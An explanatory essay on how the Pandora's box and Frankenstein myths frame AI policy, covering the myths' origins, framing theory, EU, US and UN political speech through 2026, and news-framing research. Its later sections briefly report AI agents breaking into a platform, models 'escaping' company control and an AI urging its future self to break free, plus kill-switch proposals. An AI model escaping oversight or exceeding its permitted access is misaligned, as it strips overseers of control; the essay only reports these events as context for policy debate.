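# Pandora's Box and Frankenstein as Metaphors in AI Policy Debate

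## The two stories and what they imply about AI

"Pandora's box" and "Frankenstein" are common English shorthand for human acts that go badly out of control. In Greek myth, Pandora opened a vessel and let evils loose on the world. Victor Frankenstein, in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, built a living being that came to destroy his family. Politicians, campaigners and company leaders now apply both names to artificial intelligence (AI), and listeners who know the stories can draw conclusions from them about what AI will do and what governments should do about it. Those conclusions depend on which story is used and which version the listener knows, because the popular versions differ greatly from the originals.

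### Pandora's jar

The oldest surviving account of the vessel is in *Works and Days*, which the Greek poet Hesiod composed around 700 BC. Prometheus steals fire from Zeus, the king of the gods, and gives it to humans. Zeus decides to punish them with an evil they will gladly embrace. He orders the craftsman god Hephaestus to shape a young woman out of earth and water. Athena dresses her, and Hermes gives her "a shameless mind and a deceitful nature". She is named Pandora, meaning the all-endowed, because every god has contributed something. Hermes delivers her to Epimetheus, the brother of Prometheus. Prometheus has told him never to accept a present from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepts her and recognises the evil only afterwards.

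In Hesiod's telling, humans live without toil or sickness until Pandora takes the lid off a great jar and plagues scatter over land and sea. Only Hope stays inside, because Zeus wills that the lid stop her. Hesiod's bleak moral is that nobody can escape what Zeus intends. His version lacks some of what modern speakers take for granted. He never explains where the jar came from or says that Pandora opened it out of curiosity, and he makes the whole disaster Zeus's plan. He also leaves unclear why Hope is kept in the jar. Some classicists think the jar keeps hope safe for humanity and others think it locks hope away, and the Greek word, *elpis*, can also mean the expectation of something bad.

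The jar became a box some two thousand years later. Scholars usually credit the change to the Dutch humanist Erasmus, who retold the story in Latin in his 1508 collection of proverbs, the *Adagia*. He replaced the Greek *pithos*, a large storage jar for wine, oil or grain, with *pyxis*, a box. In his version, Epimetheus opens it. The art historians Dora and Erwin Panofsky devote a chapter to Erasmus and the origin of the box in *Pandora's Box*, their history of the image. The change probably contributed to the later moral about curiosity, since a person can pick up a box and open it on a whim.

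### Victor Frankenstein and the creature

The title of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* links Victor Frankenstein to Prometheus, the thief of fire in Pandora's story. Victor is a student at Ingolstadt who discovers how to give life to dead matter. He works alone and in secret for nearly two years, using material from graves, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, and imagines that a new species will bless him as its creator. When the creature opens its eyes one November night, Victor runs out of the room, full of "breathless horror and disgust". He runs again when it comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand. The next day he finds that the creature has gone and claps his hands for joy.

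So the creature never breaks out of anything. Its maker leaves it, and at that point it has hurt nobody.

Left to itself, the creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family in a cottage. When it shows itself, they drive it away, and other people attack it on sight. It kills Victor's young brother, then finds Victor and asks him for a companion of its own kind, promising that the two will live far from people. Victor agrees and starts work. Then he fears that the second creature might refuse the bargain, or that the pair might have children, and he tears the unfinished body apart while the first creature watches. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's closest friend and, later, his bride. Victor chases it to the Arctic and dies there, and the creature leaves to end its own life.

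Shelley gives the creature no name, though people often call it Frankenstein, after its maker. In the novel, according to the "Frankenstein Monster" entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, the creature starts out gentle and becomes monstrous through rejection. In the best-known film version, from 1931, it receives a criminal's brain, so its violence comes from a faulty part and has little to do with how anyone treats it.

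The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who was tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers, made the link from the novel to robots. He introduced the phrase "Frankenstein complex" in his story "Little Lost Robot" in March 1947. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, this extended an older fear of punishment for impious creation from biological beings to mechanical ones. A character in the story grants that the complex "has a certain justification", as quoted in Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex*, and gives it as the reason for the First Law, the built-in rule that forbids Asimov's robots to harm people. Asimov himself thought the fear unreasonable. He argued that people can put safeguards in robots, just as they put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. Because a "complex" is a disorder in the person who is afraid, a speaker who uses the term has already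 partly dismissed the worry.

### How a metaphor guides reasoning

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that metaphor is a basic way of thinking. People understand something abstract (the target) through something more concrete (the source). Their standard example is "argument is war". English speakers talk of attacking a point, defending a claim, and winning or losing an argument. Stone (2026) explains in *Narrative Frames* that the target takes on the source's logic as well as its vocabulary. If an argument is a war, the other person is an enemy and a concession is lost ground. Such conclusions are called the metaphor's entailments. The metaphor also hides parts of the target, such as the possibility that two people who argue may be trying to work something out together.

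Political research uses the related idea of a frame. Stone takes his definition from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame an issue is to single out a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, and so obscure others. A well-known story can supply all four in two words, which is much of its appeal to someone who has only five minutes to speak at a hearing.

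### The stories applied to AI

Suppose a legislator tells a committee that a company opened Pandora's box when it released a new AI model, and a colleague calls the same model a Frankenstein. Both want the committee to worry. The table matches the parts of each story to the parts of this situation.

| Element | Pandora's box | Frankenstein |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The gods. For AI, nobody in particular: the person who opens the box did not fill it | Victor. For AI, the company or researchers who built the system |
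| Thing made | In Hesiod, Pandora herself. In modern use, the contents of the box: AI's many possible harms | The creature: a single AI system with aims of its own |
| Moment of release | The lid comes off: a launch, or the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system, which anyone can then copy) | No sharp moment. Victor walks away: a launch without supervision afterwards |
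| Loss of control | At once, and complete | Slow, through neglect and rejection |
| Who is to blame | In Hesiod, Zeus. In modern use, whoever opened the box or ignored the warning | Victor, for making the creature or for leaving it. In the 1931 film, largely the faulty brain |
| What can still be done | Keep other boxes shut, live with what got out, hope | Take charge of the creature, answer its claims, refuse to make another, or hunt it down |

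If AI is Pandora's box, the only decision that matters is whether to release it, because no fine, recall or repair can contain the harms again. One person is enough to open the box, so everyone else's caution offers little protection. Nobody knows the contents beforehand, and looking inside is the dangerous act, so it is hard to argue for learning by cautious trial. Whoever opens the box has no further role in the story. The metaphor can serve opposite causes, supporting a ban or a delay before a launch and, afterwards, the view that regulation has come too late and society can only adapt.

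If AI is Frankenstein's creature, its maker's duties begin when it is released, the point at which Pandora's part in her story ends. Victor has many chances to act differently, on the first night and for years afterwards, so the story suits rules that apply after a system's launch, such as monitoring, correction and liability for damage. The comparison also implies that the system is a single being with wants, which is a strong claim about present or future software. It further implies that those wants might deserve a response, which few legislators who invoke Frankenstein can mean to suggest.

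Victor's destruction of the companion is hard to reduce to a simple moral. He destroys it as a precaution, for once considering the consequences for other people, but this sets off the later murders. A reader could conclude that developers should never build a successor to a dangerous system, or that a maker who has neglected the first system cannot get out of trouble by not building a second.

The main difference is that Pandora's box is about a moment that nobody can undo, while Frankenstein is about a maker's relation to what he made, which lasts until one of them dies. A committee that accepts the first picture will focus on the decision to release an AI system, while one that accepts the second will want to know what the company did afterward. The difference is easy to overlook, and researchers who classify news coverage have tended to put the two images in one category. Some readings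 also bring the stories closer together. If readers take Shelley's lesson to be that Victor should never have made the creature, rather than that he should never have abandoned it, the novel also becomes a story about an act that nobody can undo. The historian Adrienne Mayor treats Pandora herself as the artificial being, which brings her makers and their intentions back into the myth.

Both stories also leave out regulators and paying customers, and Victor has no competitor working on a creature of his own. They mostly leave out benefits too, although in Hesiod's version the plagues are punishment for the theft of fire, and humans keep the fire.

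### From image to policy

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, reviewed comparisons of this kind in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023). He describes five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology. A metaphor can affect invention, and some scholars argue that the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its early model. It can affect who studies the consequences, as when comparing software code with legal text drew lawyers into research on software. It can also help put an issue on the agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained from vivid descriptions of the injuries, though a similar approach to "killer robots" has achieved less.

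The fourth stage is policymaking, where a comparison makes some policy tools seem natural and others odd. Officials who call AI systems "products" will turn to product-safety law, which does little about risks that arise during development. The fifth stage is legislation and the courts, where reasoning by analogy is routine. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the programs collage tools, which suggests copying. Critics of the suits compared the programs to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests fair use.

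Maas cites a 2011 experiment that gives some idea of how strong the influence is. Participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the beast version leaned further towards police and punishment, and those who read the virus version gave more weight to public-health measures, but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order. Maas's historical cases are harder to weigh, because a case study cannot separate the effect of a word from the interest behind it. He reports that the US military's habit of calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, but the military may well have wanted such a command under any name.

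Pandora and Frankenstein probably have the most influence at the agenda stage, where a speaker needs attention more than precision. Classifying AI as a "product" or "search engine" gives a judge a body of law to apply, but comparing it to Pandora's box does not. Frankenstein is a little closer to legal use, since courts already have rules on when a maker is liable for damage.

Maas also compiled an atlas of 55 analogies for AI, and neither story is in it. The nearest entries are "our creation", which he connects with parental duties towards AI, and "supernatural entity", which covers god-like AI and demons and emphasises a force beyond human understanding or control. "Our creation" overlaps with Frankenstein. No entry includes the idea from Pandora's box that a release cannot be undone, but elsewhere in the review Maas discusses the related question of whether researchers should publish AI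 models that others could misuse. Supporters of openness draw analogies with open science or with cybersecurity, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders fix it. Maas doubts that this holds for AI, because the social weaknesses that AI can exploit are much harder to patch than software.

The metaphors in the atlas can also contradict each other. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, "black box" implies that nobody can see how a system works, while "organism" implies that scientists can study how it develops and functions. Maas thinks a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He wants policymakers to check which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides, and what other metaphor they could have used.

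Stone wants to make that checking more systematic. Researchers who study political metaphor tend to draw up a new list of categories for each project, so their results are hard to compare. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database that continues Lakoff and Johnson's work, into common themes, and then revised the themes against 82 studies of political language. The resulting typology has 49 "narrative frames", with 22 main frames and 27 nested inside those. One main frame, "mythical", includes the nested frames "classical", "Judeochristian" and "spiritual".

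The paper lists the classical class without describing it. Its two worked examples are war and journey, the second mostly in the form of a race. The war frame calls for unity against an enemy and can justify extreme measures. The race frame rewards speed and pushes whatever lies beyond the finish line out of sight. Pandora's box pulls the other way from a race, since it makes haste the mistake, but Stone does not work through that contrast. The typology is also untested in one important respect: Stone leaves it to later research to find out whether different people would sort the same metaphors in the same way. (The methods section also swaps Lakoff and Johnson's labels, so that "war" in "argument is war" becomes the target.)

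Frankenstein would be a good test case for Stone's categories. Pandora plainly belongs under "classical", but an 1818 novel does not, even one subtitled "The Modern Prometheus". A coder could defend "mythical" if the speaker had in mind the impiety, "beast" if the violence, or "family" if the neglected offspring. Stone allows frames to combine, as war and race do in "arms race". A speaker who warns that a company has built a monster and cannot put it back in the box has combined Frankenstein with Pandora.

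## How the images are used in hearings, official texts and political speech

Politicians and campaigners have invoked Frankenstein or Pandora's box to argue for a law on robot liability, a ban on autonomous weapons and a new Senate committee, and in one case to argue against any new regulation. The examples here date from 2017 to November 2026. They illustrate how widely the uses vary, but not how common each use is, because they are selected cases.

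### Two texts from 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. The request, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with recitals, or reasons for acting. The first recital cites "Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's Monster", the myth of Pygmalion, Prague's Golem and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek to show that people "have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines".

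The word "fantasised" suits the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue and marries it once it comes to life. It suits Čapek's play less well, since the robots kill almost everyone. The recital contains no warning and reads more like cultural history than legal text.

The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) includes two requests to delete the Frankenstein recital from the draft, one from the Greek member Eleftherios Synadinos and one from Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg. Angel Dzhambazki, from Bulgaria, wanted to keep the recital but add that people had also "feared" the machines it describes. None of them gave reasons. Schaake and her colleagues probably disliked the tone, because they also tried to replace the next recital, in which humankind "stands on the threshold of an era", with a drier one about the marginal cost of goods and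 services. The Parliament kept the Frankenstein recital as it was and passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary page for the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans (2016) had already warned the committee in charge that Western stories about people losing control of their creations, above all the Golem, could turn the public against "smart robots" and hold back the industry. She recommended the term "autonomous robot" instead. She did not think the fear was baseless, and noted that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recently given new reasons for it. Mady Delvaux, who drafted the resolution, may have been less wary of old stories. She told Robohub that she had studied Latin, Greek and French literature and taught before entering politics.

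The rest of the resolution does not depend on Frankenstein's creature, but its main question, who is liable when a machine causes harm, could also be asked about Victor and his creation. Existing law covered harm traceable to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who should have foreseen it. Members doubted that this would work for a robot that learns from its own experience and behaves in ways nobody predicted. They asked the Commission to consider new liability rules, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. They also insisted that humans keep control of intelligent machines at all times. Members wrote that Asimov's laws must apply to the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can turn the laws into machine code.

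The programme would regulate an industry that the Parliament wanted to grow, and members said repeatedly that they did not want to stifle innovation. The recital got more attention than its role deserved. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a commentary for technology lawyers, asked whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislator.

*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), published six months later, made Pandora's box a much more active part of its argument. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter came from founders of robotics and AI companies and addressed the states that belong to a treaty on particularly harmful weapons. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 founders from 26 countries, among them Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.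 They warned that autonomous weapons would make war too fast for humans to comprehend, and that despots, terrorists and hackers could use them against civilians. "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close," they wrote.

The letter's signatories implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" does not appear in the letter, but an explicit call for a ban appears in the title of the Future of Life Institute's press release. The image of Pandora's box could lead readers from the general plea to a ban, because if nobody can easily shut the box again, the obvious protection is not to open it.

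"Hard to close" is milder than the myth, in which closing the jar late only keeps Hope inside. Under the milder wording, a late treaty could still be useful, and the signatories had reason to expect delay. The expert group they were addressing was due to meet for the first time that week, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions.

The founders also wrote that they felt "especially responsible", because others might turn their technology into weapons. This part of the letter is closer to Frankenstein than to Pandora, who made nothing, because the founders were asking governments to restrain what others might do with their work. Nine years later, American politicians were arguing about whether AI companies had any right to make such a request.

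### Other images in formal debates

Clear references to Pandora's box or Frankenstein are harder to document in hearings and parliamentary debates on AI than in letters and interviews. In several prominent debates, other comparisons appeared in the headlines and official summaries.

When the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". According to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*, Zhang wanted the UN to coordinate work on guiding principles. The image fits that aim because a runaway horse is still useful once its rider regains control.

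The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* reports that speakers at the Council's open debate in September 2025 called AI a "double-edged sword". What a sword does depends on who holds it, so the comparison points towards rules on use and leaves out the possibility that AI might act on its own.

In July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired a US Senate hearing on principles for regulating AI. He said that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that the science-fiction image of a device out of control held people's attention. But he argued that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). He wanted Congress to act sooner than he thought it had on social media. A senator making that case has good reason to avoid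 mentioning Frankenstein, because opponents could dismiss the warning as fiction.

By September 2026 another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff of California, was describing developers' loss of control over AI agents as "science fiction come to life" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He wanted a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company. Blumenthal had rejected the science fiction label, but both senators were urging Congress to act quickly.

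These meetings last for hours, and their full transcripts may well contain a Pandora or a Frankenstein that no summary mentions.

### September 2026: the monster on the loose

The month's argument began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months, warned on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current Anthropic employees backed him publicly and that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies endorsed his call.

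Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, responded by proposing a Senate select committee devoted solely to AI. He later argued that AI differs from the internet, which had no autonomy when people switched it on, and from nuclear weapons, which cannot decide whether they are used. He said that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is on the loose" and that "Congress needs to act," as quoted in Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026).

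Another version of the line had already appeared on 14 September, when Hale (2026) used *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* as the headline for an article about lawmakers who wanted AI guardrails before the midterm elections. The wording is so close that the lawmaker was probably Gallego. The difference between the versions matters for policy because somebody might still stop a monster that "is escaping", while one that is "on the loose" has already got away.

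Unlike many speakers, Gallego uses the name Frankenstein for the maker. His Dr. Frankenstein is the AI industry, or at least the insiders who had spoken up that week, and in the metaphor they serve as witnesses. Their warning carries weight because they built the technology and, in Coxon's case, gave up shares in the company to speak out. But they have also admitted that they cannot cope, so the duty to act passes to the state. In a brief scene near the end of the novel, Victor similarly reports the creature to a magistrate in Geneva, who hears him out and tells him that catching it will probably be impracticable.

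Senator Gallego's proposal was much calmer than the image of a monster already on the loose. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, his office's press release about his letter to the Senate's two party leaders, mentions neither Frankenstein nor the monster. Gallego cited an estimate that AI could add nearly $7 trillion to the world economy over ten years, and argued that Congress could act without first settling the experts' disagreements about risk. The committee would have members and leaders from both parties, and it could subpoena witnesses and would recommend laws. It would not start until the next Congress, in January 2027.

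One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that predictions so extreme usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The lawmaker still favoured a select committee because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI in depth.

Gallego's demands grew over the autumn. By late November he wanted Congress to ban AI that trains itself, require safety checks before new models are released and seek an arms-control-style agreement with China and Russia, according to Focal News' *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). His September metaphor could have supported any of these policies, so it does not explain why he moved from one to the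 next.

### September 2026: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

Vice President JD Vance used the same novel that month to argue against regulation. On All-In, a business and technology podcast, he complained that people at the frontier of AI were announcing that they had "built Frankenstein" and then proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, as quoted in the Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). He also said that if the cat was already out of the bag, they should build defences.

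Vance said that Anthropic's newest models amounted to a hacking tool, and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get the means to do so. He wanted AI developers to "look inward", stop building dangerous systems and give defensive tools to companies that asked for them, rather than ask the government for regulation.

In Vance's version Frankenstein is the creature, so the story has nobody whose testimony might count, and the makers appear only as the people at fault. This partly fits the novel, since most readings blame Victor and nobody else could have prevented the disaster. It fits the AI industry less well. Victor could have ended the danger by stopping his work, but Coxon complained that several companies were racing each other. One company stopping would not stop the others, so a sincerely worried company has an obvious reason to want rules that bind everyone.

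A defensive tool that finds weaknesses in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder get in, so a developer that releases it widely may help both. Restricting access, which Vance presented as a failure of responsibility, can also be a precaution, though his complaint is stronger when a company gives defenders nothing.

Vance was less consistent about the companies' motives. On the podcast he said that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest, and that Amodei's position was "not about regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour his own company. But according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026), he told reporters in the same period that it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse, which implies a trick. He added that he did not think Americans "should be scared of anything".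 This comes close to the charge of technopanic, or alarm out of proportion to the danger, although his Frankenstein remark makes little sense unless there is something to be scared of.

Galbraith (2026) thought the ambiguity was deliberate. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, published in the left-leaning magazine Salon, describes a "half-skeptical act" that could serve as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Vance's remarks are consistent with this judgement about his motive, but also with his distrusting both the technology and the companies and not having worked out how the two go together.

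The headline of CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) also used the name "Frankenstein" without the argument around it, continuing "JD Vance Warns of 'Frankenstein'". Anyone who read only the headline would have thought the vice president agreed with Gallego.

### Before and after the release

Vance used two images, a monster still under construction and a cat already out of the bag, and gave a separate instruction for each. In most of the other cases, too, the request varies with when the speaker places the dangerous moment. Speakers who place it in the future tend to ask for a ban or a halt, as the company founders did in 2017 when they described Pandora's box as still unopened, while those who place it in the past tend to ask for defence or regulation.

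Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, mainly treats the escape as something that has already happened. The Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) appeared on his website on 6 August, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lieu compares AI to a zoo animal, but his worry is the one that politicians usually attach to Frankenstein. His bill would make developers build into every AI system a switch that lets a human shut it down. Delvaux's report had recommended something similar for robots in 2017. Requiring a kill switch assumes that systems will sometimes get out, and it offers a remedy that neither Pandora nor Victor Frankenstein had.

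The pattern is only a tendency, because a speaker can believe that one thing has escaped and still call for a ban on the next. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control." He added that it was "not too late to avoid disaster". Yet in support of his later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, he said that AI was already "escaping" the companies' control. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to his office. On this view, today's models may already be out of Pandora's box, but superintelligent ones do not have to be built, so a second box can stay closed.

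The image of Pandora's box can also support a more despairing conclusion, that rules have come too late and people can only adapt. None of these politicians drew that conclusion, perhaps because it would give voters no reason to elect them.

Sanders and Vance gave the companies almost the same order but disagreed about what should happen if the companies ignored it. Sanders wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would step in, whereas Vance left the matter to the companies and offered no way to make them comply. Gallego went straight to Congress. All three positions fit the story of Frankenstein, because the novel leaves open who should step in when a man makes something dangerous and fails to take charge of it. The European Parliament's approach in 2017 shows that the choice between maker and state is partly false, because a liability law makes the maker pay for the damage but needs a legislature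 to write it and a court to enforce it.

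## What news analyses and framing experiments have found

Speeches and open letters show how politicians use Pandora's box and Frankenstein as metaphors, but not how often the public encounters these metaphors or whether they change anyone's mind. Researchers have studied both questions mainly through a single category of news coverage, "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science", and their results depend heavily on what that category includes.

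### One category for both stories

The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet included Pandora's box and Frankenstein's monster as one category in a 2009 list of eight frames for science news. He built on the work of William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who had studied how American media discussed nuclear power and in 1989 described a "runaway" storyline, in which people have started something they cannot control. In this tradition, metaphors, catchphrases and pictures are among the devices that can call up a frame. Nisbet also held that writers can use the same frame to argue for a technology, argue against it or take neither side.

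Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, quotes Nisbet's description of the category, which covers calls for precaution against possible catastrophe, technology that is out of control, and the idea that the "path is chosen, no turning back". The last idea belongs most clearly to Pandora, but Obozintsev left it out of the manual for coders, the people who sort the articles. Obozintsev told them to look for a need for "precaution or action" in the face of catastrophe and "out-of-control consequences", so an article could qualify without implying that anything is irreversible.

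Neither wording captures the Frankenstein story any better, because neither mentions a maker who abandons what he has made. A high count in this category would show that journalists often write about AI as a danger that could get out of control, but it would not show which of the two stories their readers have in mind.

### How often the frame appears in the news

Obozintsev searched a news database for American items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and randomly sampled a tenth of the 632 results. The sample had 37 items from The New York Times, 13 from The Washington Post, eight from USA Today and six from CNN. The search also covered Fox News and MSNBC but returned nothing from them. Each item could carry several frames, so the frames' shares add up to more than 100%.

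| Frame | What coders looked for | Items (of 64) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social progress | AI improves life or solves problems | 43 | 67% |
| Pandora's box | Possible catastrophe, consequences out of control | 21 | 33% |
| Conflict and strategy | Who is winning or losing, for example in developing AI | 20 | 31% |
| Economic development | Investment, market benefits and risks | 15 | 23% |
| Scientific uncertainty | What experts know and do not know | 12 | 19% |
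| Morality and ethics | Right and wrong, limits crossed | 8 | 13% |
| Public accountability | Public or private interests, control, transparency | 5 | 8% |
| Middle way | A third option between opposed views | 2 | 3% |

(The thesis prints the social progress share as 57%, but 43 of 64 is 67%.)

Obozintsev concluded that most coverage was positive, despite the alarming headlines people tend to remember. That conclusion comes from the frame counts, because the manual has no separate item for tone. The figure for Pandora's box is also uncertain. A second coder sorted a fifth of the sample, about 13 items, and agreed with the first coder on more than 80% of them for this frame. But Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was so low that Obozintsev warned chance might explain much of the agreement.

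The manual did cover references to popular culture. Nine of the 64 items named a fictional AI, most often from the Terminator films or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and five of those nine used the Pandora's box frame. The manual's list of such references does not include Pandora or Frankenstein, and the thesis does not report how many articles named either.

A later study found similar proportions. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that 55% of the coverage they examined from March to October 2020 used the social progress frame and 33% used the Pandora's box frame. The similarity makes the one-third figure a little more believable.

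In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI coverage in six German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People appeared more often than robots, although critics often complain that editors illustrate any story about AI with a humanoid robot. The coverage as a whole balanced opportunities with risks.

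Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They describe three debates: how developers make AI, whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. They do not apply this scheme to Pandora or Frankenstein, but it could help separate the two stories. Comparing AI to Frankenstein's creature implies that it has something like a mind, while Pandora's box is mostly an argument for slowing development down.

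All this material dates from 2024 or earlier. The balance may well have shifted since, particularly in September 2026, when warnings from AI company staff dominated the news from Congress.

### The images people choose for themselves

Brewer and colleagues also asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave a neutral answer such as "robots" or "computers". Coders classified the answers of another 13% as Pandora's box and 9% as social progress, whereas in the news media social progress ranked above Pandora's box. A further 11% mentioned science fiction. Coders agreed with each other much more than in the thesis, perhaps because short answers are easier to classify than articles.

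The most common Pandora's box answer, at 22%, was that AI would take over or end the world. Another 16% concerned surveillance and 15% concerned lost jobs, but neither fits the stories well. A company that replaces its staff with software still controls the software, and its staff are worried about that control.

People whose answers fell under Pandora's box scored about a quarter of a point lower than others on a five-point scale of support for AI, after the researchers controlled for politics, education and other differences. The image may not have caused this difference, since someone who already dislikes AI is more likely to think of something gloomy.

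For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues had nearly 13,000 Americans complete the phrase "AI is like" between May 2023 and August 2024, and got 11,790 usable answers. They used software to group the answers by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20. In the largest groups, people compared AI to a calculator or similar tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%).

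Folklore and fairy-tale characters accounted for 78 answers, or less than 1%. Cheng and colleagues give the fairy godmother, Icarus, angels and the devil as examples, but not Pandora or Frankenstein. About a tenth of all answers fitted none of the 20 groups, and a few of those may have mentioned Pandora.

The closest metaphor to Pandora's box is probably the genie, since "the genie is out of the bottle" means much the same thing. Genies, wizards and fortune tellers made up 4% of answers, but the people who chose them were mostly thinking of what a genie can do and rarely of the bottle. Of the 20 groups of metaphors, only the smallest, in which AI is a thief, was cold on average by the researchers' automated measure of warmth. The metaphors became warmer and more human-like over the period.

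The wording of the question must explain part of this. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", which invites comparisons to tools such as calculators more than to catastrophes. Someone who compares AI to a search engine could still worry about it and understand a senator who mentions Frankenstein. Still, the answers suggest that few Americans think of either story unprompted, so when the images appear in a debate about AI, a speaker has probably introduced them.

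### Experiments with texts about AI

In March 2018 Obozintsev tested whether the two most common news frames affected readers. About 300 communication students received an invitation to take an online survey for course credit, and 176 completed it. Each read one of four versions of a New York Times column about devices that detect emotions. One version added a passage on benefits, such as better medical treatment (the social progress frame). Another added a passage on dangers (the Pandora's box frame), a third added both, and the control version had neither.

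The Pandora's box passage mentions neither Pandora nor Frankenstein. It describes how insurers might raise fees for customers who show signs of depression, and how employers might give bored staff more work. Both prospects are unpleasant, but in each case the machine does what the company using it wants, and a legislature could ban the practice the following year. Nisbet's frames for ethics or public accountability would fit the passage at least as well.

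Participants then rated how enthusiastic, hopeful, worried and afraid they felt on four-point scales. They also judged whether AI would do society more harm than good, how safe it was and whether it might threaten humanity. Finally, they rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including one that machines may become smart enough to control humans.

Obozintsev averaged enthusiasm and hope into an index of positive emotion and tested the frames' effects with analysis of variance. Neither the social progress frame (F(1,180) = 2.16, p = .14) nor the Pandora's box frame (F(1,180) = 0.93, p = .34) had a discernible effect on positive emotion by itself. But the two interacted (F(1,180) = 5.12, p = .03), so the effect of one depended on whether the other was present. Students who read both passages reported stronger positive emotions. Worry and fear did not change (every p was above .2),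 and neither did any of the opinions about AI.

Obozintsev suggests that an article which admits the dangers is more believable when it turns to the benefits. That is plausible, particularly as many students already associated AI with robot uprisings and the Terminator. Luck is also a plausible explanation. The analysis involved more than thirty significance tests, and at the usual threshold one or two would come out positive even if the texts had no effect at all. The survey also did not check whether students had read the article. (The statistics imply about 184 participants, slightly more than the 176 who are said to have finished.)

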